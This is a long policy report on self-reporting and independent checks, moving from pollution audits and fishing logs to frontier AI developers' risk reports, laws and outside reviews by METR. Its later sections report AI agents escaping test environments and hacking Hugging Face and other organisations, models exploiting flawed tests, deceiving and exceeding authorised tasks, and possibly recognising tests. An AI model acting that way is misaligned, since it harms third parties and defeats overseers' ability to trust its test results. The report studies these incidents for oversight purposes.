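Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant, including new pollution control equipment, and a benefit of $7,300. They warn that the estimate of the damage from pollution may not apply to Gujarat and that their cost estimate is incomplete. Even so, the benefit could be much smaller than they estimated and still exceed the cost.

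### From experiment to regulation

The Gujarat regulator adopted part of the package. The regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. The new guidelines require auditors to be randomly assigned, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* notes, and auditors' work is subject to double-checking.

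India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required random assignment of registered auditors nationwide, under the Environment Audit Rules it issued in August 2025. A separate agency must monitor the auditors' performance, possibly through backchecks. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and they list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit, among an auditor's duties. The auditors' independence will therefore depend largely on how the guidelines reconcile that duty with random assignment and whether companies will pay their auditors directly.

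In a permanent scheme, auditors, backcheckers and plants will get to know one another, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors. A two-year trial could hardly test for this.

### Fishing logbooks that a camera can contradict

Regulators can also leave the measuring to the firm if they have a good record to check it against. In British Columbia, boats that catch groundfish such as halibut and rockfish with hooks or traps have worked this way since 2006. Skippers count their own catch, but cameras record every haul.

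The Canadian government told the industry to account for its whole catch, including the fish it threw back, or risk losing the fishery. Many boats had a crew of only one or two, and putting an observer on every trip would have cost too much. *Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009) describes the alternative that skippers and government managers spent two years designing.

The skipper logs the number of each species caught in every haul, including fish thrown back. Sensors on the winches and a satellite positioning system record when and where the boat fished. The crew must hold each fish in front of a measuring board, in view of the camera, before releasing it, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program*.

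Within two weeks of landing, reviewers watch the video of about 10% of the hauls, chosen at random. They watch one haul if the trip had up to 14, and two if it had 15 to 24. If their counts match the log within a set tolerance, the whole log becomes the official record. If not, the owner may have to pay for reviewers to watch all the video from that trip, and for an observer on the next trip.

A skipper could still log a fish honestly and dump it later to save quota. To detect this, the crew must keep every rockfish until the boat docks, where independent staff count and weigh the catch. The dockside count also contributes to a rating that helps determine how much video footage reviewers watch, according to EDF's *Catch Shares & Monitoring Systems* (2011).

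The design solves two problems that the certified smoke readers had. The video is a lasting record that someone else can examine. The skipper has to complete the log before knowing which hauls the reviewers will pick, so it doesn't help to be careful only on the day of an inspection.

### How accurate are the logs?

Because reviewers choose hauls at random, researchers can also use their counts to estimate the total catch without relying on the logs. Stanley and colleagues tried this for yelloweye rockfish, a species whose decline had helped prompt the reform. In the 2008–09 season, reviewers counted 8,101 of these fish in the hauls they watched, and skippers had logged 8,099. Scaled up to all 24,916 hauls, the video counts gave a total of about 71,700, compared with 72,400 in the logs and 72,200 at the dock.

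The 95% range around the video estimate runs from about 52,000 to 94,000, so the test could have missed moderate under-reporting. *Validation of Hook-and-Line Catch Estimates*, a thesis on the same fishery, later examined four other species and found that the system gave good information in most cases.

A skipper who understands the tolerances could also exploit them by leaving 5% of the fish out of the log and dumping another 5% before landing. The skipper might then pass both checks and still hide about a tenth of the catch. Skippers who helped design the system thought this was unlikely, because they found it hard to pass even when they were trying to be accurate, and a deliberate error would leave less room for accidental ones.

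Missing video is a more serious weakness. Reviewers watched no video on 6% of trips and fell short of the 10% target on about another 3%. The causes included broken equipment, poor light, slime on the lens and, especially in earlier years, skippers who hadn't switched the system on. Stanley and colleagues recommended looking for boats that repeatedly had unusable video, since a skipper can defeat the audit by spoiling the footage.

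The system cost about 2.6 million Canadian dollars a year, or roughly $2,000 per trip, including dockside checks that already existed. The industry paid about three-quarters of this. Archipelago Marine Research (2011), which supplies the monitoring, put the cost of the video audit at about $200 per day at sea, or 3% of the value of the catch. It estimated that watching all the video would have cost about $500 a day, and using observers instead would have cost about $800.

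### How many checks are enough?

To save money, the industry and the government asked what would happen if reviewers watched 5% of hauls instead of 10%. The answer depends on how often a skipper cheats. If someone submits n false reports and the regulator checks each report with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it checks at least one false report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| False reports | 5% checked | 10% checked | 20% checked |
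|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 93% |
| 24 | 71% | 92% | 99.5% |

If a regulator checks 10% of reports, a firm that falsifies its monthly report for a year has a 72% chance of having at least one false report checked. If the regulator checks only 5%, the chance falls to 46%. If the firm kept falsifying reports, the regulator would on average first check the 20th false report instead of the 10th.

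A higher rate also reduces the penalty needed to deter false reporting. Under the earlier condition for truthful reporting, raising the rate from 5% to 20% cuts that penalty by three-quarters.

These figures assume that a check always exposes a false report. If it does so only half the time, checking 20% of reports works no better than checking 10% with a perfect check. Video review comes closer to perfect because reviewers see the same fish that the skipper counted. A backcheck ten days later measures different smoke or water, so one mismatch might just mean that the plant polluted more that day. The Gujarat researchers dealt with this by averaging the differences over nine pollutants and looking for auditors whose readings were consistently too low.

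The checks also have to be hard to predict, unlike the sampling visits that Southern Water's staff learned to anticipate.

### Replacing people with instruments

China tried to make air quality data more reliable by automating the monitors. City governments had a reason to cheat because the central government judged their leaders partly on environmental results. From 2013, China built a national network of about 1,500 automated stations that sent readings directly to the central authorities.

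Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the fact that cities automated their pollution monitoring on different days. Actual pollution is unlikely to jump on the day a city switches to automated monitors, so a sudden rise in the reported figures suggests that the old ones were too low. They made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after the switch, and found that reported levels of coarse particles (PM10) rose by 35% and stayed higher.

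Reported pollution rose in more than 70% of the cities, according to the American Economic Association, although the increase was statistically significant in only 33 of them. Under-reporting therefore seems to have been widespread, and it was worse in poorer and more polluted places.

Some of the jump could have come from the new instruments, if they gave higher readings than the old ones. That would explain a larger rise in dirtier cities, but not why reported pollution did not rise in more than a quarter of cities. False data also affected people who had nothing to do with the regulation. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that residents had been underestimating the danger.

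### Tampering with the air instead of the data

Automation made it harder to change the figures, so some officials changed the air that reached the instruments. A common trick was to spray water near a station to lower its particle readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, so the instruments measured filtered air. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that the officials sometimes took the material out when readings fell suspiciously low, then put it back when pollution rose.

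In 2016 the central government responded by taking the stations away from the cities. It hired and paid six private firms to run them. It assigned each firm stations in cities scattered across several provinces, partly to stop the firm from getting too close to local officials. In principle, this made the operators as independent of local governments as the auditors in the Gujarat experiment were of the plants they audited.

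Staff from one of the six firms nevertheless took part in tampering in Linfen, Shanxi province. Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, describes how people there cut the readings by 30% to 50% by blocking the air inlets, spraying the sensors, blowing air at the sampling ports with electric fans and restarting the equipment at night. In 2018 the authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and the operator's staff, and a former director later received a two-year prison sentence. The operator lost its qualification and went on an industry blacklist.

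### Side contracts

Beyond Linfen, Fisman and colleagues found signs of a less visible problem across the country. City governments couldn't choose or pay the firm that ran their monitoring stations, but they could hire it for other work. The probability that a city had given a contract to its future operator was 12.5% before the reform, and it rose by 16.6 percentage points afterwards. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted and so had more to gain from good air quality figures.

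After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings at its stations fell, but satellite measurements of the same area didn't. Environmental enforcement against factories within 15 kilometres of a station also declined. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities, collusion cancelled out between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement.

Yang points out that a city may hire a firm that already works there for ordinary reasons, such as convenience or price. The satellite data also have a coarse resolution of about 10 kilometres. If a city moved polluting activity a few kilometres away from a station, the station would correctly record a fall in pollution while the satellite average stayed the same. Convenience doesn't explain why the contracts depended on the age of the city's leader. But the evidence that the contracts led to false readings is weaker than the evidence that cities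 sought the contracts for political reasons.

Yang also argues that the reform was still worthwhile, because cities that could once tamper for free now had to give real contracts in return. It may be better to judge independence here by how expensive it makes a false figure than to treat it as something a measurer either has or lacks. India's 2025 rules are meant to make false figures more expensive still by barring an auditor from any other contractual relationship with the company it audits.

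Even with honest operators, a monitor measures only the air around it. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that local governments targeted the areas near automated monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2%. That reduction was real, but it made the monitors' readings less representative of the rest of the city.

### Choosing between the safeguards

Each of these measures deals with a different weakness, and none deals with all of them.

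| Safeguard | What it is best at preventing | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns auditors and sets their fees | Auditors' dependence on the firm | 45,000 rupees per audit in Gujarat, up from 24,000 | Careless work, bribes, side contracts and clean-ups before a planned visit |
| Unannounced backchecks | Falsified readings, and errors by the first measurer | A second measurement at every site checked | Violations on other days, and collusion by the backchecker |
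| Random review of a complete video record | Selective timing and false logs | About 200 Canadian dollars per day at sea | Small errors within the tolerance, and spoiled video |
| Automated instruments | Selective timing and altered figures | Equipment and maintenance at every site | Tampering at the inlet, shutdowns and pollution elsewhere |

Honest errors need the least expensive remedy. If a laboratory has calibrated an instrument badly, splitting a sample with another laboratory can reveal the error, though GAO found that this won't expose a plant that diluted the water beforehand. Changing who pays the laboratory wouldn't fix the calibration, and might delay the repair if a new auditor has to learn how the plant works.

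Automated instruments can prevent selective timing, but only if someone investigates gaps in the data. The US air monitors that Mu and colleagues studied tended to stop working when officials expected bad air. England's planned "open monitoring" of sewage works will rely more on automated data, so it will need rules for missing readings. In the US, for example, power stations must fill gaps with estimates that are unfavourable to them.

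The best option against deliberate falsification seems to be a random check by someone the firm doesn't choose, with a penalty large enough to deter it. Gujarat and British Columbia both used this combination, although only Gujarat tested it against a control group. Neither regulator had to repeat every measurement. Employee tips are still important, because an insider may know about dilution or a blocked inlet that a later check would miss.

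Random checks are much less useful for a decision that a firm makes only once. If the regulator checks a fifth of all reports, a plant that falsifies 24 monthly reports is almost certain to have at least one checked, but a firm that falsifies a single crucial figure has an 80% chance of avoiding a check. For a one-off figure like Hamaoka's earthquake estimate, the regulator would have to check every submission.

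## What do AI developers report about their own safety tests, and how good are the reports?

Frontier AI developers make most of the testing decisions that a regulator makes for a wastewater plant. They choose which dangers to test for, design or buy the tests, decide what result would count as too dangerous, and judge whether a model has reached it. As at Hamaoka, outsiders mostly see the company's conclusion and whatever supporting material it selects.

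### From test to published report

A developer starts with a framework, a written policy that names the catastrophic harms the developer worries about, such as help with making biological weapons. For each harm, the developer sets a threshold at which it promises stronger safeguards or closer study. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Staff then run the safety evaluations. To test hacking ability, they might give the model some tools and a practice network, and record how often it breaks in. To test for deception, they might stage a situation in which lying would help the model finish its task. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that some evaluations run with the usual safeguards switched off to measure the model's underlying behaviour. Contractors also take part, such as the testing company Irregular,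 which has worked on cybersecurity evaluations of Claude.

The company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and publishes its findings in one of two forms. A system card accompanies a new model and summarizes its tests. In a risk report, the company covers its models over a period, sometimes including models it uses only internally, and argues that they pose an acceptable risk.

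| Step | Who does it | What outsiders normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harms and thresholds | The developer | The published framework |
| Build and run the tests | The developer's staff and contractors | A description and summary scores |
| Examine what the model did in each test | The developer's staff | Selected examples |
| Decide whether the model crossed a threshold | The developer's management | The conclusion and an argument for it |
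| Use the model internally before release | The developer | Very little, unless a risk report covers it |
| Publish | The developer | A public version, often with redactions |

Anthropic tried out the second form in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". (A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer didn't intend.) By August 2026 the company was publishing a 186-page report on three kinds of risk: misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

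Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour (claim 3 of 8 in the misalignment chapter). Anthropic bases this on four arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports at most "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

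Combining several arguments that a model is safe works well only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four kinds of evidence would miss a badly misaligned model half the time. All four will miss it only one time in 16 if they fail independently, but one time in two if they all fail whenever the model realizes that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

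An inspector can check a discharge report by sampling the water, but no such sample can verify a judgment like "somewhat unlikely". An outside reader has to assess the argument and evidence behind it, which takes expertise and access. Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude, which can hardly count as independent because Anthropic trains Claude.

Developers can also change their own thresholds, whereas a factory would have to ask its regulator to change a limit. The August report contains revised thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a reader who compares its ratings with earlier ones has to check whether the models or the thresholds changed. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects to a more basic change. In a list reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says the third version of the Responsible Scaling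 Policy dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### What the law requires

Three US states and the European Union legally require parts of this process, but under all four laws the developer still does most of the measuring.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency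 Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. But it doesn't give the state a general power to test models, so officials who doubt a developer's summary have no equivalent of an inspector taking their own sample.

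The duty to publish also applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and the developer initially decides whether an update is substantial. If it decides that an update is minor, it can rely on the earlier model's tests, even if the update made the model considerably more capable. Without new test results, outsiders would find it hard to show that the decision was wrong.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold. It too requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

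Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the value of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Developers that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model by the time they release it, and must involve independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies. OpenAI and Anthropic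 have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The Commission has much stronger powers to check than California does. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

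For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million would be 0.002% of revenue, while the 3% maximum would be $1.5 billion. In the earlier condition for truthful reporting, the American penalty for a false statement (G) is too small to deter much false reporting by itself. If a false report let the company release a profitable model even a day earlier, the gain could easily exceed the fine. Lawsuits, lost customers and employees who go public are probably stronger deterrents. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the prison term that a US plant manager risks for falsifying water data.

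### What outside reviewers found

The most detailed outside checks of these reports come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Donations fund it, and it doesn't accept payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. This makes it more independent than a laboratory that a factory hires, but it still depends on each company for access.

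METR reviewed the August report's misalignment chapter in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They checked its argument, much as GAO had checked records without sampling the water.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. As the models improve, the conclusion could become wrong, and the next report might not show it.

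The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if every sentence in the public report was true, it was incomplete, in the sense used for pollution data, and someone who read only that report would have had too favourable a view of the safeguards.

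Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text. That speaks well of Anthropic, since the review was not flattering. The arrangement is still weak, because the public might not learn of a review that a company had vetoed.

In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much better access. The review looked at the danger that AI could speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

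Disagreements like this are hard to settle because the tests are no longer informative. According to a cybersecurity commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated this risk "low" with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had become saturated. Once models solve nearly all the tasks in a test, their scores can't show how far their abilities extend beyond it. The company then has to rely more on judgement at the point when the extent of those abilities starts to matter.

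The second review came out of a wider study of Anthropic's pace of development. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. METR warned that the estimate might not apply to messier work, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change.

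Outsiders can't easily check that estimate because Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The risk of helping competitors go faster has no real equivalent in wastewater monitoring, because publishing a plant's discharge data doesn't help others pollute.

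METR at least had the right to say whether redacted information had been important to its findings. It made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment that also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is a useful compromise because readers learn that information is missing and whether it mattered.

Reviews have also led to corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In March, however, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model generally presented the evidence clearly.

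Three days after publishing a risk assessment of its Mythos Preview model in April, Anthropic corrected a passage about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a safeguard. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Publishing the correction was good practice, since the original wording could have given readers too much confidence in the monitoring.

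Almost all of this evidence concerns Anthropic, because it has published long risk reports and invited METR to criticize them. The evidence does not show that Anthropic's reports are worse than those of companies that publish less.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators in six areas, two of which are directly relevant to self-reporting.

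| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

Eight of the nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for assessing risk, and Meta got the same grade for both. The experts therefore seem to have been more worried about the quality of the three leading companies' risk assessments than about their secrecy. More disclosure would help outsiders see a test's weaknesses, but it wouldn't make the test better.

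Four of the eight companies that the institute had also graded the previous winter received lower overall grades in July, and one received a higher grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models became more powerful.

The grades are expert opinions about what companies publish or tell the institute, so a company that tests carefully but says little will get low grades. They don't measure how accurate the reported results are. To measure that, someone would have to repeat the tests, as the backcheckers did in Gujarat.

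A narrower approach is to check whether a report gives enough detail for an expert to judge each test. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, does this for chemical and biological tests. It asks, among other things, whether a report explains:

- what danger the test is meant to measure, and how staff built and graded it
- how hard they tried to get the model's best performance
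- how people did on the same test
- how the result affected the company's decision.

A test score means little unless the report also gives the average score of human specialists and the number of attempts the model was allowed. A score of 60% on a virology test is alarming if specialists average 40%, but much less so if they average 90%. The score is also less reassuring than it looks if staff gave the model only one attempt, when a determined user would make a hundred.

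Even a complete report can describe a poor test. Anthropic has warned that small design choices can change results, including whether the questions are multiple-choice. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest. It will score about 55% if each question has four options (40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%), but 40% if the questions are open-ended. If the company's threshold is 50%, the model crosses it only in the multiple-choice format.

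A company that has tried both formats can report only the one it prefers, and the reader won't know about the other. None of the US state laws described above has an equivalent of EPA's rule against selective reporting, and it would be hard to write one without first agreeing on the methods.

Refusal rates can mislead in another way, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail to direct people in crisis towards help. According to Ryan, Anthropic also warned that testing with a single question can miss dangers that emerge over a long conversation. A model might handle the first message well and give harmful information by the fifth.

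### Bad news that companies reported themselves

AI developers have sometimes published bad results from their own safety tests or acted on them. Their reports would be of little use if they included only good news.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

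This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, even when the delay is expensive. It is weaker evidence that the standard was right, because OpenAI both set the standard and ran the tests, and a model that wrongly passed would have left no comparable record.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the company's internal software, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

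Anthropic then reported three incidents of its own. Irregular had set up a test environment incorrectly, so Claude had real internet access when it should have been working in a simulation. Claude entered the systems of three outside organizations, mostly by simple means such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic has since made its test environments more secure and temporarily stopped many of the tests that give models internet access. The pause is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the company with less information about how its models behave online.

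These disclosures are weaker evidence of candour than they appear. A hacked organization may notice the intrusion and trace it, so the chance of discovery (q) was probably much higher than for a problem inside the company.

Other admissions are harder to explain this way. The August risk report revealed that Anthropic had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the automatic filters meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests. The company raised its estimate of that risk as a result. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report also described accidental training on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering any of this.

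A company can also disclose an event but present it too favourably. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence that Claude had misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and Amodei agreed the company could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but it doesn't fully explain why Claude then attacked real organizations.

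METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, have investigated the Hugging Face incident, and METR is now examining Anthropic's. Both developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Insiders have also begun to speak out, as they did in many of the pollution cases. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in protest. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". This is a serious charge from someone who knew the reports so well, but it is not an accusation that data were falsified.

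### The EU's inquiries

The escapes also became the first test of the EU's new powers. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' reporting, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

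The companies replied on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts doubted in October that the Act covered the incidents, because both took place during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which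 he said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested another ground for applying the Act, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly.

California's law has a similar gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test without hurting anyone, the incident might well meet neither definition, and the developer would then have no duty under that law to report it.

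The EU's inquiries could affect what companies disclose in future. Virkkunen had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organizations, according to Punto Informatico, but the requests she announced went to OpenAI and Anthropic. If disclosing an incident brings an investigation and keeping quiet doesn't, the cost of reporting (r) rises and other developers have more reason to stay silent. The Commission can limit this effect by examining companies that have disclosed little just as closely. For the same reason, inspectors in Kaplow and Shavell's model most often visit firms that report no violation.

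The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organizations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. It still has to get most of the answers from the companies, but a misleading reply to a formal request can now bring as large a fine as the breach it conceals. OpenAI and Anthropic faced no such penalty for misleading statements in what they chose to publish in the summer.

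## Would certified in-house evaluators and self-submitted data suit AI safety tests?

Frontier developers already test their own models and report the results. A regulator could build on this by certifying the developers' staff, much as smoke schools certify a plant's employees to read smoke plumes, and relying on the data the developers submit. The idea has some merit because outsiders find AI models hard to test well. Unlike smoke readers, however, AI evaluators have no settled method to apply, and the models they test can react to being watched.

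### Why developers are well placed to run the tests

A developer's staff can examine a model's internal workings, switch off its safeguards and look up how the company trained it, but outsiders usually can't. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often have only "black-box" access, meaning they can put questions to a model and read its answers. They also tend to get days instead of weeks for testing. Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deception by AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

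NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, was promised five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. It got four and had to narrow its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 are often necessary. A developer's own team can start months earlier, while the model is still in training.

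Expertise is also scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that specialist nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers change their models and the surrounding software so often. An in-house team can rerun the tests after such changes.

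Confidentiality is also a concern. Evaluators who see the probabilities behind a model's answers can work out details of its design, and those who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. In biology, even the test questions and answer keys can be too dangerous to share widely.

These are good reasons to do much of the testing inside the company, but weaker reasons to do all of it there. Someone has to monitor a plant's outfall every day, and it is reasonable for the operator to do it, but outsiders lack access to an AI model mainly because the developer hasn't granted it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show trade secrets to potential buyers in "clean rooms", isolated environments with strict rules on who sees what. Something similar may work for AI, though a trial of secure joint testing by Anthropic and the UK institute had covered only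 small systems that weren't in commercial use.

### What the developer controls

A bad result can delay a product or force the developer to add safeguards that annoy customers. The developer also decides which tests to run, how hard to try and how to describe the outcome, and it can bias any of these choices without writing anything false.

The statement "We found no evidence that the model can plan a cyberattack" does not show whether testing lasted three days or three months. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own industry body, lists flaws that reviewers look for, including treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence and using supportive data selectively.

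Anthropic's risk reports and system cards run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in an essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Boeing, where one unwelcome judgement could hold up a very valuable product, is therefore a closer precedent than smoke school.

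### The result depends on how hard the tester tries

AI evaluators try to bring out the most that a model can do, which they call "elicitation". Extra effort at this changes the thing being measured, unlike in smoke reading, where trying harder doesn't make the plume darker.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes tests of models' hacking ability that the UK institute ran on practice networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. Scores also depend on the "harness", the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the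 relevant parts.

Careless scoring can push a result the other way. METR measures an AI model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded. Both estimates were based on the same model behaviour and differed only because reviewers had read the records carefully.

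Testing effort matters a great deal when dangerous successes are rare. If a model completes a harmful task in 2% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 200 attempts, the chance is 98%. A developer that stops at ten will usually be able to report truthfully that it never saw the model succeed.

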